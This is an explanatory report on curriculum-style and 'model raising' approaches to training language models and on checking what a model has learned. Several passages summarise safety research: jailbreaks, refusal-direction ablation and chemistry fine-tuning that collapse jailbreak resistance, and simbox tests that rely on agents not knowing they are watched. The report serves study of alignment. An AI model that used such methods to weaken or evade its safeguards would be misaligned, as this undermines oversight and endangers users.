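# Curriculum-style training of AI systems and verifying what they have understood

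## What a curriculum is and what it means to check understanding

Curriculum-style training means showing a machine-learning system its training material in a deliberate order, or on a deliberate schedule, instead of shuffling everything together. The name comes from schooling, and some researchers take the comparison further by proposing to teach an AI system in stages, as schools teach children, and to check how it has interpreted the material at each stage before moving on. This raises the questions of whether it matters what the system sees first and how a teacher can tell what the system took from what it saw.

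Most of the systems this report covers are language models. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and developers then train them to behave as assistants. The training material ranges from ordinary web pages to documents that explain how the model should behave and why. Checking what a model has understood matters because it can get every exercise right and still have learned a rule its developers didn't intend.

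### Turing's child machine

The idea of educating a machine is about as old as the idea of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write a program that imitates an adult mind, but he wanted a quicker method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and giving it "an appropriate course of education". He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make the starting program easy to write. The experimenter would develop the program and the education together by teaching one machine, seeing how well it learned, changing the design and trying again.

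Turing proposed teaching with punishment signals, which would make the events just before them less likely to recur, and reward signals, which would make them more likely. He noted that if the teacher has no other means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. So he also wanted an "unemotional" channel, a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders, and he expected it to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed. Language-model training now uses both channels, with text in bulk and reward signals towards the end.

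Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He did not say how the teacher might learn more about the machine's inner workings.

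### A formal definition

Turing's "course of education" has no definition in his paper. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing example z from the full training material, the material from which the learner should ultimately learn. A number λ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and at each point every example z has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1. The learner then trains on the distribution

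Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) × P(z)

where the sign ∝ means: multiply, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The sequence of distributions is a curriculum if, as λ grows, the entropy of Q_λ rises and no example's weight ever falls. Entropy measures the diversity of what the learner sees; it is low when a few examples take all the probability and highest when every example is equally likely. At λ = 1 all the weights equal 1, so Q_1 is simply P, the full distribution.

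This invented example uses five addition exercises that are all equally likely in the full material. Each cell gives the weight, followed by the resulting probability.

| Exercise | Stage 1 (λ = 0) | Stage 2 (λ = ½) | Stage 3 (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 2/7 | 1, 1/5 |
| 4 + 5 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 2/7 | 1, 1/5 |
| 17 + 8 | 0, 0 | 1, 2/7 | 1, 1/5 |
| 36 + 47 | 0, 0 | ½, 1/7 | 1, 1/5 |
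| 68 + 57 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1/5 |
| Entropy | 1.00 bits | 1.95 bits | 2.32 bits |

The probability of 2 + 3 falls from stage to stage because more exercises share the total, but its weight stays at 1. Dropping the two easiest exercises once the harder ones arrive would break the definition, which keeps earlier exercises in use.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't specify what makes an example easy. In their experiments, they chose a measure of difficulty to suit each task. They trained a network to classify shapes by starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moving to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general (two stages are enough for a curriculum). They expected a benefit because a curriculum resembles a continuation method, in which one first minimises a smoothed version of a difficult function and then gradually removes the smoothing,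 in the hope of reaching a better minimum. Experiments on the order of training examples can test whether language models benefit in the same way.

The word has since taken on a broader meaning. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a curriculum as a signal that scores each piece of material, plus a scheduling rule that uses the scores to determine the model's exposure to the material over time. The schedule can run in any direction. Some recent methods favour the examples the model is most uncertain about, and others favour examples of middling difficulty. A static curriculum fixes the signal and schedule in advance, while an adaptive one updates them based on the model's current state, which is closer to what a schoolteacher does.

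### How developers train a language model today

Developers of large language models already use curricula in this wider sense. The evidence comes from developers who publish their training methods; the companies behind the leading closed models disclose much less.

Olmo 3 is about as well documented as such models get. It is a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the Allen Institute for AI released it together with its training data and intermediate versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the following sequence:

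- In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of broad material.
- In midtraining it reads another 100 billion tokens, which the team selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into this mix to prepare for later stages.
- A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, accustom it to long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue text but has had no training as an assistant.
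- Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training, shapes the base model's behaviour. The model first imitates example responses, then learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally receives rewards, many of them for answers that a program can check.

Pretraining took up most of the 32-billion-parameter model's training time. It lasted about 44 days, while midtraining took a day and a half, the long-document stage about a day and all of fine-tuning about nine days. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents another fully open model, trained on AMD chips with the same sequence of stages. Researchers also use this pattern in smaller experiments. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave their models 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining before fine-tuning.

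Midtraining is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that it has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that mixes more specialised data with pretraining data. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, towards zero during this phase. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) counts the extension to long documents as part of midtraining, whereas Ettinger and colleagues list it separately.

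The order of the material depends mostly on its source, its quality and the skill it should build. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a "two-phase curriculum" for a model with 550 billion parameters: 15 trillion tokens from a mixture that favours diversity, then 5 trillion from one that favours quality. In the second phase, the share of web pages fell from about 49% to about 38%. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the word curriculum for a schedule in which the model trains on 10 trillion tokens, then again on the best 1 trillion of those, and then on data selected with a still higher quality threshold, with long documents added.

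The Solar schedule would not count as a curriculum under the 2009 definition. Bengio and colleagues required weights and diversity to increase, but the schedule's second step discards nine tenths of the material, which reduces both. The school analogy also fits badly, because the developers start with all the material and finish with the best of it, while schools do not start young children on everything.

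Pretraining seldom takes difficulty into account. One reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that the corpora are so large that most methods set one weight per source or cluster of documents instead of judging each document separately. Difficulty signals are more common in fine-tuning because the datasets are much smaller and give richer feedback. Document length is perhaps the nearest thing to an easy-to-hard order in base model training, since the long texts come last.

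Developers also test between stages. The Solar team tracked the average score across more than fifty benchmark measures. It climbed and then stalled during the 10-trillion-token stage, rose again in the stage that used the best trillion tokens, and slipped slightly in the long-document stage. A developer can use such an average to judge how well the model performs, but not to identify which rule produced the right answers.

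### Why right answers leave the rule open

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein of 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) covers it at length. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus", and that to be consistent with her own past she should have answered 5. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes the function out in full:

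x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but nothing the woman has calculated so far counts against it. She could have worked through all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and addition and quus would have given the same answer for every pair.

The lesson for machine learning is that a finite set of examples underdetermines the rule a learner acquires, because many rules fit the same examples. In the five exercises above, the learner has met no number larger than 47 by the end of the second stage, so a learner of quus would have a perfect score. An adaptive curriculum that promotes pupils based on their score would promote both this learner and one that had learned addition. The last exercise, whose answer is 125, does rule out quus. It does not rule out a similar rule that departs from addition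 at 69, and since any finite record of sums has a largest number in it, the sceptic can always propose a rule that departs from addition only above that number. Stating the rule in words does not settle the matter, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words as well.

Kripke goes much further and claims that no fact about the woman settles what she meant. He calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and philosophers have been looking for a flaw in the argument, or a way to live with it, ever since. Someone training a machine needs only the argument's first step. The learner will produce some output for 68 + 57, and if the examples do not determine that output, the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure do. Researchers use "generalisation" to mean what a trained system does on inputs unlike its training examples.

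The same gap exists when the lesson is about conduct. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant declines to help burglars. The rules "decline what would harm someone", "decline anything about locks" and "decline whatever sounds criminal" all fit these conversations. But they lead to different responses when a tenant is locked out of her own flat, or when a burglar asks politely. The developer meant to teach the model about harm, so the rule about harm is the intended interpretation, meaning the rule, fact or value that the teacher wants the learner to take from the material.

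### Three kinds of check

One way for a teacher to check whether the learner arrived at the intended interpretation is to test it on cases that the training material left out, preferably ones on which the candidate rules disagree. For the woman in Kripke's story, 68 + 57 is such a case. The sum 20 + 30 would not help even if she had never worked it out before, because both rules give 50. For the model that declines to help burglars, the locked-out tenant is a useful test case for the same reason as 68 + 57.

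A teacher can also ask the pupil questions. Turing used the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that education needs no particular senses so long as there is "communication in both directions between teacher and pupil". A language model can answer in words, which makes it easy for the pupil to communicate with the teacher. The teacher might ask the model what "plus" means for numbers above 57, what a batch of examples has in common, why a certain answer is right, or what it would do in a new situation.

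Finally, researchers can inspect the inside of the network. As it processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model can record. Researchers often read them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and answers yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. They fit the coefficients on inputs whose answers they already know, such as sums with and without a number of 57 or more, and then test the probe on new inputs. If it sorts those clearly better than chance, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

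## Proposals to raise a model instead of training it

Turing wanted to educate a machine because he thought it would save programmers work. Several recent writers want to do it to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system goals that match human ones. The psychologist Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, recommends learning from the people who bring up children, such as grandparents and preschool teachers.

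The fullest proposal of this kind for language models is *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). Aydin and colleagues object that developers train a model to behave well only after pretraining has given it most of its skills, along with whatever values the raw text happens to contain. They compare this to putting lipstick on a pig. Users can still jailbreak the leading models, getting them to do things they were trained to refuse, and later fine-tuning can accidentally undo the good behaviour. Under "model raising", developers would instead rewrite the pretraining text so that the model acquires values together with knowledge and skills, in the hope that these will be hard to separate.

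### Five changes to the training text

Ordinary pretraining text comes from many authors, and a model trained on it can imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues propose presenting all of it as the experience of one observer. For instance, the text of *Moby Dick* would follow the words "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*. Let's start". They expect a model trained this way to default to a single role, a digital "I". All its skills and values would be tied to that "I", which they hope would make the skills harder to use against the values.

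This frame does little more than introduce the text. They would also like richer frames in which the "I" lives through something. In one sample, the "I" reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data and sees how one lie required more lies, which eventually destroyed the scientist's legacy and harmed public trust in research. They also contrast a dry encyclopedia entry on forestry with a kind grandfather's explanation of sustainable forestry, which includes some lessons about stewardship.

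Some of the experiences would be conversations, because Aydin and colleagues believe that people learn empathy and trust by taking part in social life rather than watching it. A grandfather tells the "I", "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you", and the "I" replies that this makes sense. The model learns to predict a script containing both sides of the conversation rather than taking part in it, because it needs basic language ability first. Turing wanted teacher and pupil to communicate in both directions, but here the teacher also writes the pupil's lines and so learns nothing from the pupil's agreement.

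They would also order the training data from basic to complex instead of shuffling it as usual. To teach honesty, they would have the model read simple definitions first, then historical examples of corruption and its consequences, and finally hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They cite no evidence that a language model learns values better in this order.

The last element is commitment to values from the first training token. It has no sample of its own because it follows from the others. Aydin and colleagues think it plausible that undesirable personas (characters the model can imitate, each with its own traits and values) would become established less easily in a model that was first exposed to a clear set of values.

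### Who would write the lessons

The corpus is too large for people to rewrite, so an existing language model, the teacher, would do it. Aydin and colleagues admit that the teacher would have only superficial, "lipstick" alignment, but they argue that this is good enough because jailbreaks come from malicious users, who would have no access to the teacher while it rewrites the corpus. The student model would learn only from the teacher's text. Over time, the teacher would pass on all its knowledge together with the values, as though it were "reborn" in a morally steadier form.

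That argument covers attacks on the teacher but not the teacher's own mistakes. Even without an attack, the teacher may have learned to decline anything about locks when its developers meant to teach it about harm, and it would then write that rule into the whole corpus. Reading the corpus might not reveal the problem. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which traits passed between models through data that never mentioned those traits.

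Aydin and colleagues concede several costs:

- Someone has to choose the values before training starts, and stating values to a machine unambiguously is a notoriously hard problem. They reply that the text might convey them without a formal list, as children can become decent people without being able to recite the rules.
- A raised model might not adapt easily to new roles, whereas companies like a neutral base model that they can tune for many products. They doubt that such a model is neutral, and they ask what a product is worth if a cunning prompt can subvert it.
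- Rewriting the corpus would take a large one-off effort.
- The approach might not be enough by itself, in which case it could still serve as an extra layer of security.

They report no experiment and describe their aim as providing food for thought.

### A test of two of the elements

A little over a year later, three of the five authors supervised an experiment that covers part of the proposal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the original text of the corpus and inserted short comments into it. They gave a language model a constitution, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave, and had it write first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents. Half of the selected text was harmful and half was benign. The reflections average 53 tokens, and each begins at a random point in the document and responds only to the text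 before it. A special marker marks the change of speaker, and the same marker later introduces the assistant's answers in conversation. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training text, so this method takes far less computation than rewriting the corpus.

The main comparison is between 3-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and others not at all. The first two were trained on exactly the same tokens and differ only in when the reflections appeared. All the models then had the same fine-tuning, on 300,000 conversations with answers written to fit the constitution.

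The model with early reflections followed the constitution best on multiple-choice questions. It also did better on moral dilemmas that its training had never targeted. In one of these, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections and 18 points less often than the model without reflections. At a smaller scale (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens), the gaps were about 4 and 2 points. Late reflections worked as well as early ones against jailbreaks, or slightly better.

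This is decent evidence for an early commitment to values, though Minder and colleagues caution that their models are small by current standards. The experiment also gives some support for writing the reflections in the first person. When they rewrote the reflections in the third person, the smaller model followed the constitution only slightly better than a model trained without reflections. They kept the documents in their original order, so the experiment doesn't test the scaffolded sequence. It also doesn't test lived experience or family conversations, because the first-person passages only comment on the documents, and 90% of the documents have no such passages.

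The result gives less support to Aydin and colleagues' hope that values and skills would become so hard to separate that models "couldn't even function" without their values. Minder and colleagues removed the direction in the model's activations that carries refusals. Jailbreak resistance collapsed and the values weakened, although the early models kept their lead, but general capabilities were unaffected. In another test, they trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of one set of direct jailbreak requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and it returned to about 2% only when they mixed in some of the original safety examples.

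The improvement on the dilemmas also required fine-tuning conversations that matched the character in the reflections, a condition that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Still, the early model retained some of what it learned in pretraining. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited particular articles of the constitution, it still cited those articles 21% as often as before, on average, while the model without reflections never cited them.

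Wu and colleagues looked more closely at what first-person text teaches, using fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They trained each of ten language models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Every reaction in a training set came from the same belief about oneself, such as being incapable. The models then answered a clinician-written questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for every belief in the study. Many of the situations concerned things the training had left out, such as how a person copes or explains what happened. On those, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

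Wu and colleagues also tested the same sentences in different forms. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies in conversation, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man called Sam, and 13.8 when they were entries in the model's own thought record. The thought record had less effect than the report about Sam, even though it was in the first person. They conclude that grammatical person matters less than whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies. If that also holds in pretraining, "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" may be a weak frame, because it resembles a diary more than a reply. But third-person reflections did poorly in the pretraining experiment, which suggests that grammatical person does matter there, so the question is open.

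One of their results should worry anyone who plans to write a childhood for a model. When asked factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on reactions that reflect a belief in being incapable said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The effect appeared on general-knowledge questions even though the training text was about matters such as late buses. A corpus in which the "I" is always a pupil who agrees with the grandfather might likewise teach the model something unintended about itself.

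### Age, history and caring thoughts

Other plans come from online forums and are much rougher. One set of notes on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, sketches two curricula, though its author calls the notes unfiltered brainstorming. The first curriculum is graded by age. A model would start with the physical world, ordinary objects and simple acts that a child could recognise as right or wrong, then move on to abstract stories, complicated social situations and the moral choices that adults face. Developers could use reading-level scores and parental warnings to sort the texts. The author also borrows the educator Maria Montessori's idea that young children should have realistic material before fantasy, and suggests that a language model needs this even more than a child does because it can't observe the world to check, for example, whether trains talk.

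The second curriculum is chronological. The model would read ancient Greek texts, then Roman ones, then those of the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the modern period, so that it has the historical background to each work before reading it. This order conflicts with instilling good values early, since many ancient writers take slavery for granted. The surviving ancient works also amount to very little text compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

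Neither curriculum includes a test that the model must pass before the next stage. The author suggests studying the order in which abilities emerge during pretraining, as Piaget did with children, but as basic research. In the same notes, the author also raises the possibility of removing all first-person sentences from the corpus, so that the model might not apply to itself attitudes that only suit a being with its own goals. Aydin and colleagues want the opposite, though both ideas come from thinking about how a self develops.

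Another forum proposal would have existing language models write out the thoughts that a wise and caring reader might have, and developers would weave these thoughts into all of the training text, without dividing it into stages. Each block of thoughts would open with the same seven declarations, including one of care for every human being. Because every idea in the training text would appear beside a good thought, the author expects harmful thinking to become statistically improbable. The proposal includes no way to check this. Minder and colleagues partly tested a similar idea, and their reflections did improve the model's choices, but the chemistry result suggests that harmful thinking would stay improbable only until the next round of training.

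### Growing up in a simulation

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, put more work into how to test AI agents than into what to teach them. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a closed virtual world in which AI agents are born, grow up, cooperate and compete without ever finding out that it is simulated. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would be full fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology.

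The stages are changes in what motivates the agent. At first, it seeks empowerment, which Cannell describes as maximising the mutual information between its actions and its future observations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells you about another, so an agent has more empowerment when its actions reliably affect what happens next. Seeking empowerment gets the agent to learn without constant rewards from a teacher, but the drive is selfish. Meanwhile, the agent has to predict others, so it builds a model of what they want. By the end of its childhood, it should be driven by the values or empowerment of others instead of its own empowerment. It may learn badly or misjudge others if this change comes too early, and may already be powerful and selfish if it comes too late.

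Panels of human judges would score how well each agent serves the others. The judges could read the agents' thoughts as well as observe their conduct, and the agents would not know about the judges, so they could not learn to please them. In the final test, an agent wins great magical powers and can either give up its life to bring back and empower all the other agents, or rule the world permanently at their expense. The other agents could also inspect the winners' worlds and choose which one to come back to. Cannell also worries about the agents' religion, because an agent that expects judgement after death has a selfish reason to behave well.

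These tests work only if the agent doesn't know it is being tested, so Cannell would keep computers, and even the concept of simulation, out of the simulated worlds. A language model pretrained on web pages has read about both. The agent that passes would also not be the one people use. Cannell mainly wants to test designs rather than individual agents, and his cost estimate includes a separate final training run outside the simbox. Trusting that final agent would mean assuming that a design that produces altruists in a world of villages and magic will also produce them in ours. As with addition and quus, which agree when both numbers are below 57, two designs could produce the same behavior inside the simulation and different behavior outside it.

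### The same upbringing for a different learner

The main objection to these proposals is that children don't get their values from upbringing alone. A baby is born with evolved drives and reactions that determine what it learns from a kind word or a scolding. A learner without them could learn nothing from the same kind word, or something quite different. Developers who want to raise an AI system with love, as parents raise a child, would first have to build a system that responds to love as a child does.

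In the post *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with a human childhood "in all of the relevant ways", perhaps with a loving mother and peers it has to learn to play with. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (the transistors, the architecture and the learning algorithm). In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri answered that he was talking about AI, not rocks, Byrnes described an AI that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then spends ten years playing chess against itself. Although it lives with the same loving family, it learns only which chess positions are good.

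Byrnes then discussed traits that children are born with. Most children play with others because they have a drive to play, without adults having to force them. If an AI lacks this drive, its childhood isn't human-like, and if programmers build the drive in, then much of the result comes from nature rather than upbringing. A child says "I'm hungry" when it is hungry, but a system trained to predict video of a household would say it when the people in the video were likely to. If the system had an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help predict the video. Byrnes also noted that people created Nicaraguan Sign Language without having had a language to learn from, and he doubted that networks starting from random weights could do the same.

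Viteri thinks that the range of competent minds is fairly small, and he notes that accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal features, such as curve detectors. He expects the same pressure to act on values, because he sees them as built out of concepts. His example is a hypothetical species of octopus that invents the kind of network behind today's language models. The octopuses would first need factories, supply chains and cooperation on a huge scale, which he believes would have given them reasonably human values. To raise an AI, he proposed a "kindergarten phase" in which language models exchange messages while they train on related text. If a model were dishonest, the others would stop sending it messages, and it would lose information that it needs.

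Byrnes was not persuaded that communication makes people kind, since he had known high-functioning sociopaths who communicated as much as anybody. He asked what would happen if someone built an AI exactly like a sociopath's brain and raised it in a loving family. Viteri agreed that it would grow up to be a sociopath. He then narrowed his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. He did not specify the level or define "matters more", so the claim is hard to test. Even if it is true, it is little reassurance about earlier systems, because Viteri expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and to be able to kill people in between.

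Byrnes seems to have clearly the better argument about childhood, but part of his evidence shows less than it appears to. He cites twin and adoption studies finding that, abuse and neglect aside, personality depends substantially on genes and hardly at all on how parents raise their children. Those studies compare people who all have human brains and mostly grew up in ordinary homes, so they can't show what happens to a neural network when developers change everything it reads.

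The objection also weakens the analogy with childhood more than it weakens model raising itself. A language model doesn't need a play drive to imitate a narrator who behaves well. Byrnes allowed that an AI might behave like a child after a great deal of imitation learning from children, which he called "not a crazy hypothesis" but a different topic from childhood. Aydin and colleagues describe their proposal in terms of lived experience, but it is a plan for imitation learning, and the experiment with reflections shows that imitation can affect choices in new situations. However, they can't use the fact that children brought up kindly often become kind as evidence that a network trained on stories of a kind upbringing will do the same.

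Cannell accepts that some machinery is necessary and proposes a way to supply it. He notes that babies are born with a crude face detector, little better than a smiley-face detector, and thinks it helps the brain find the far better face circuits that develop through learning. He suspects empathy gets connected in a similar way. Designers could train some early agents, locate the circuits that represent what others want, and install a pruned copy in later agents as a guide. This is a design sketch, and he reports no trial of it.

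### Lessons without an exam

Suppose a developer followed the honesty curriculum. The story of the scientist who falsified data fits both "do not lie" and "do not lie if the lie might come out", because the scientist's lies did come out. The grandfather's advice fits both kindness to everyone and kindness only to people who can return it. To find out which rules the model had learned, the developer would need to test it on a lie that nobody could discover and on a stranger who could never repay a favour.

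Neither Aydin and colleagues nor the forum curricula describe a test of this sort at any stage, except for Cannell's final choice, in which the agent that saves the others gives up its life and can expect nothing back. Minder and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar dilemmas, but only after training, and by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to prepared answers. This shows which answer the model rates as more probable but not why. As the curriculum stands, the developer's only signal to move on from the definitions of honesty to the history of corruption would be that the model had finished the definitions.

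## Ordering training text from easy to hard

Aydin and colleagues want a model to read simple definitions of honesty before it meets hard dilemmas, and the age-graded plan from LessWrong also starts with simple material. Both proposals assume that a language model turns out better if the easy material comes first. Researchers can test this more directly than most claims about upbringing by training two copies of a model on the same text, sorted by difficulty for one and shuffled for the other, and comparing the results.

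### Starting small

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman published an early test of this kind in 1993. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Such a network reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Many of the sentences had relative clauses, as in "boys who the dog chases walk", where the network has to keep track of the plural "boys" to expect "walk" instead of "walks". The network failed to learn the grammar when it saw the full mixture from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he wiped its memory after every three or four words at first and less often later. Elman suggested that a young child's short memory might help the child learn language, because it has much the same effect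 as simple lessons.

In 1999, Rohde and Plaut reported that they could not reproduce the need to start small. Their networks learned similar grammars from the full mixture at least as well as from a staged sequence, and the full mixture did better still when they made the language more natural by limiting which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had needed simple sentences first to make up for poor training settings, particularly starting weights that were too close to zero.

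### What is easy for a language model

Sorting a large corpus requires a difficulty score that takes little compute to calculate. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) considers fifteen scores and keeps six that measure different things: how far compression shrinks a text, how varied its vocabulary is, how readable it is by the Flesch formula, how many tokens it needs per word, how long it is, and how badly another language model predicts it. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) uses three: the average age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and the variety of verbs (the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs).

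Such scores often differ from a teacher's idea of difficulty. Elgaar and Amiri sorted text by word frequency, from rare words to common ones, because trained models had larger prediction errors on passages full of common words. Children's first reading books use the opposite order. Program code came early, partly because the software gives a score of zero to words missing from its word lists. The passages ranked hardest included strings of insurance keywords and a list of Spanish verbs with translations.

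Developers who have ordered training text by difficulty disagree about which kinds to sort. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) sorted mathematics and code but not web pages, because staging those by educational level changed the mixture too much. *ZGCM-1* (2026), in a first stage of 0.99 trillion tokens, sorted general text by the complexity of its vocabulary. It left code and mathematics unsorted, on the grounds that word statistics in code reflect boilerplate rather than depth of reasoning. As a result, the model predicted code and mathematics better, but it predicted general text, the only kind that had been sorted, slightly worse, by 0.03 to 0.09 bits per byte.

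### Choosing text and ordering it

Zhang and colleagues trained over 200 models, and their main experiments used half a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of English web text. In the simplest design, they sorted a fixed set of documents. In others, they divided a larger pool into ten equal groups by difficulty and drew from the groups at a set pace. Linear pacing takes a tenth of the tokens from each group in turn. In quadratic pacing, if the groups run from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest) and T is the total number of tokens, group i supplies

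t_i = T × (i + 1)² / 385

where 385 is the sum of the squares from 1 to 10. The easiest group therefore supplies about 0.3% of the text and the hardest about 26%.

With strict sorting, five of the six difficulty measures put the model ahead of the shuffled baseline for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but then the lead narrowed. Sorting by vocabulary kept some of its lead, with a best score 1.8% above the baseline's. Sorted text worked best as a warm-up before shuffled text. After 10 billion sorted tokens and another 10 billion shuffled ones, the model scored 2.6% above the baseline, or 3.5% if the second stage started from the best intermediate version instead of the last one. The lead was about 3.1% with training extended to 100 billion tokens, and 2.0% in a model with 3 billion parameters.

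A sorted curriculum could also help by delaying bad text. If a model peaks before the end of the sequence, its best version was never trained on the hardest documents, many of which are noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three settings where the model had peaked early. In each, they shuffled the text the model had trained on up to its peak and trained a new model on it. The new models beat the baseline, so leaving text out explains part of the gain. But they did worse than the models trained on the same text in order, which is decent evidence that order itself matters. The control doesn't cover quadratic pacing, where the model trains on a harder mixture than the baseline and might benefit from the mixture alone.

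The tests are rather weak for models this small. Zhang and colleagues report that one such model scored 19% on ARC-Challenge and 18% on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives about 25%, and 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. These benchmarks are three of the eight in their average and probably add little but noise. However, the researchers ran six of the most promising settings three times each, and the gains held up on average.

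### Larger models and longer training

Elgaar and Amiri trained for much longer. They used Pythia, a family of openly documented models, in sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained each size on 300 billion tokens four times, once in each of their three orders and once shuffled. At 1 billion parameters, they had the resources to run only the verb order and the shuffle. Every run used the same passages, so only the order differed.

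They first looked at whether a curriculum changes the course of learning. At regular points in training, they took 14 measurements of the network's weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers a sequence of underlying states from observations. With five states, the smallest network went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the text. The curricula changed only how long it spent in each phase and which text it read during that phase. The LessWrong notes had suggested studying the stages of pretraining as Piaget studied children, and on this evidence a curriculum doesn't create new stages.

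The curricula made small models more stable. In models of up to 70 million parameters, the gradient noise scale was higher for shuffled text than for sorted text. A gradient is the adjustment to the weights that training computes from a batch of text, and the noise scale is the variance of the gradients across batches divided by the squared length of their average. In models of up to 160 million parameters, the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions, came to depend on too few directions late in shuffled training, and prediction errors rose again. The sorted runs mostly avoided this. The differences had nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri don't claim a lasting advantage at 1 billion.

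One grammar test shows the same narrowing. The model has to rate a sentence like "Ann found the cup that Tom took" as more probable than "Ann found what Tom took the cup".

| Parameters | Sorted by verb variety | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| 31 million | 74.2% | 55.5% |
| 70 million | 77.5% | 63.9% |
| 160 million | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| 410 million | 82.2% | 83.7% |

Elgaar and Amiri singled out this test because the difference was large, but other tests showed the opposite effect. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most two" by about 14 points on average. When they reversed the verb-based ordering for a 31-million-parameter model, most of the accuracy advantage disappeared, so the direction of the ordering mattered.

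They also point out that sorting the text by difficulty tends to group it by source. Their frequency order moves material from the code site GitHub towards the beginning, medical abstracts towards the middle and general web pages towards the end. The model may therefore have benefited from the sequence of subjects rather than from increasing difficulty. Sorting separately within each source would help to settle this, but they have not done it.

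### Saving the best text for the smallest steps

Another problem comes from the learning rate. Developers usually lower it during training, which shrinks each step, so that the weights can settle. A curriculum puts the hardest or best text at the end, when the steps are smallest. If the rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, the first tenth of training accounts for 19% of the total step length and the last tenth for 1%.

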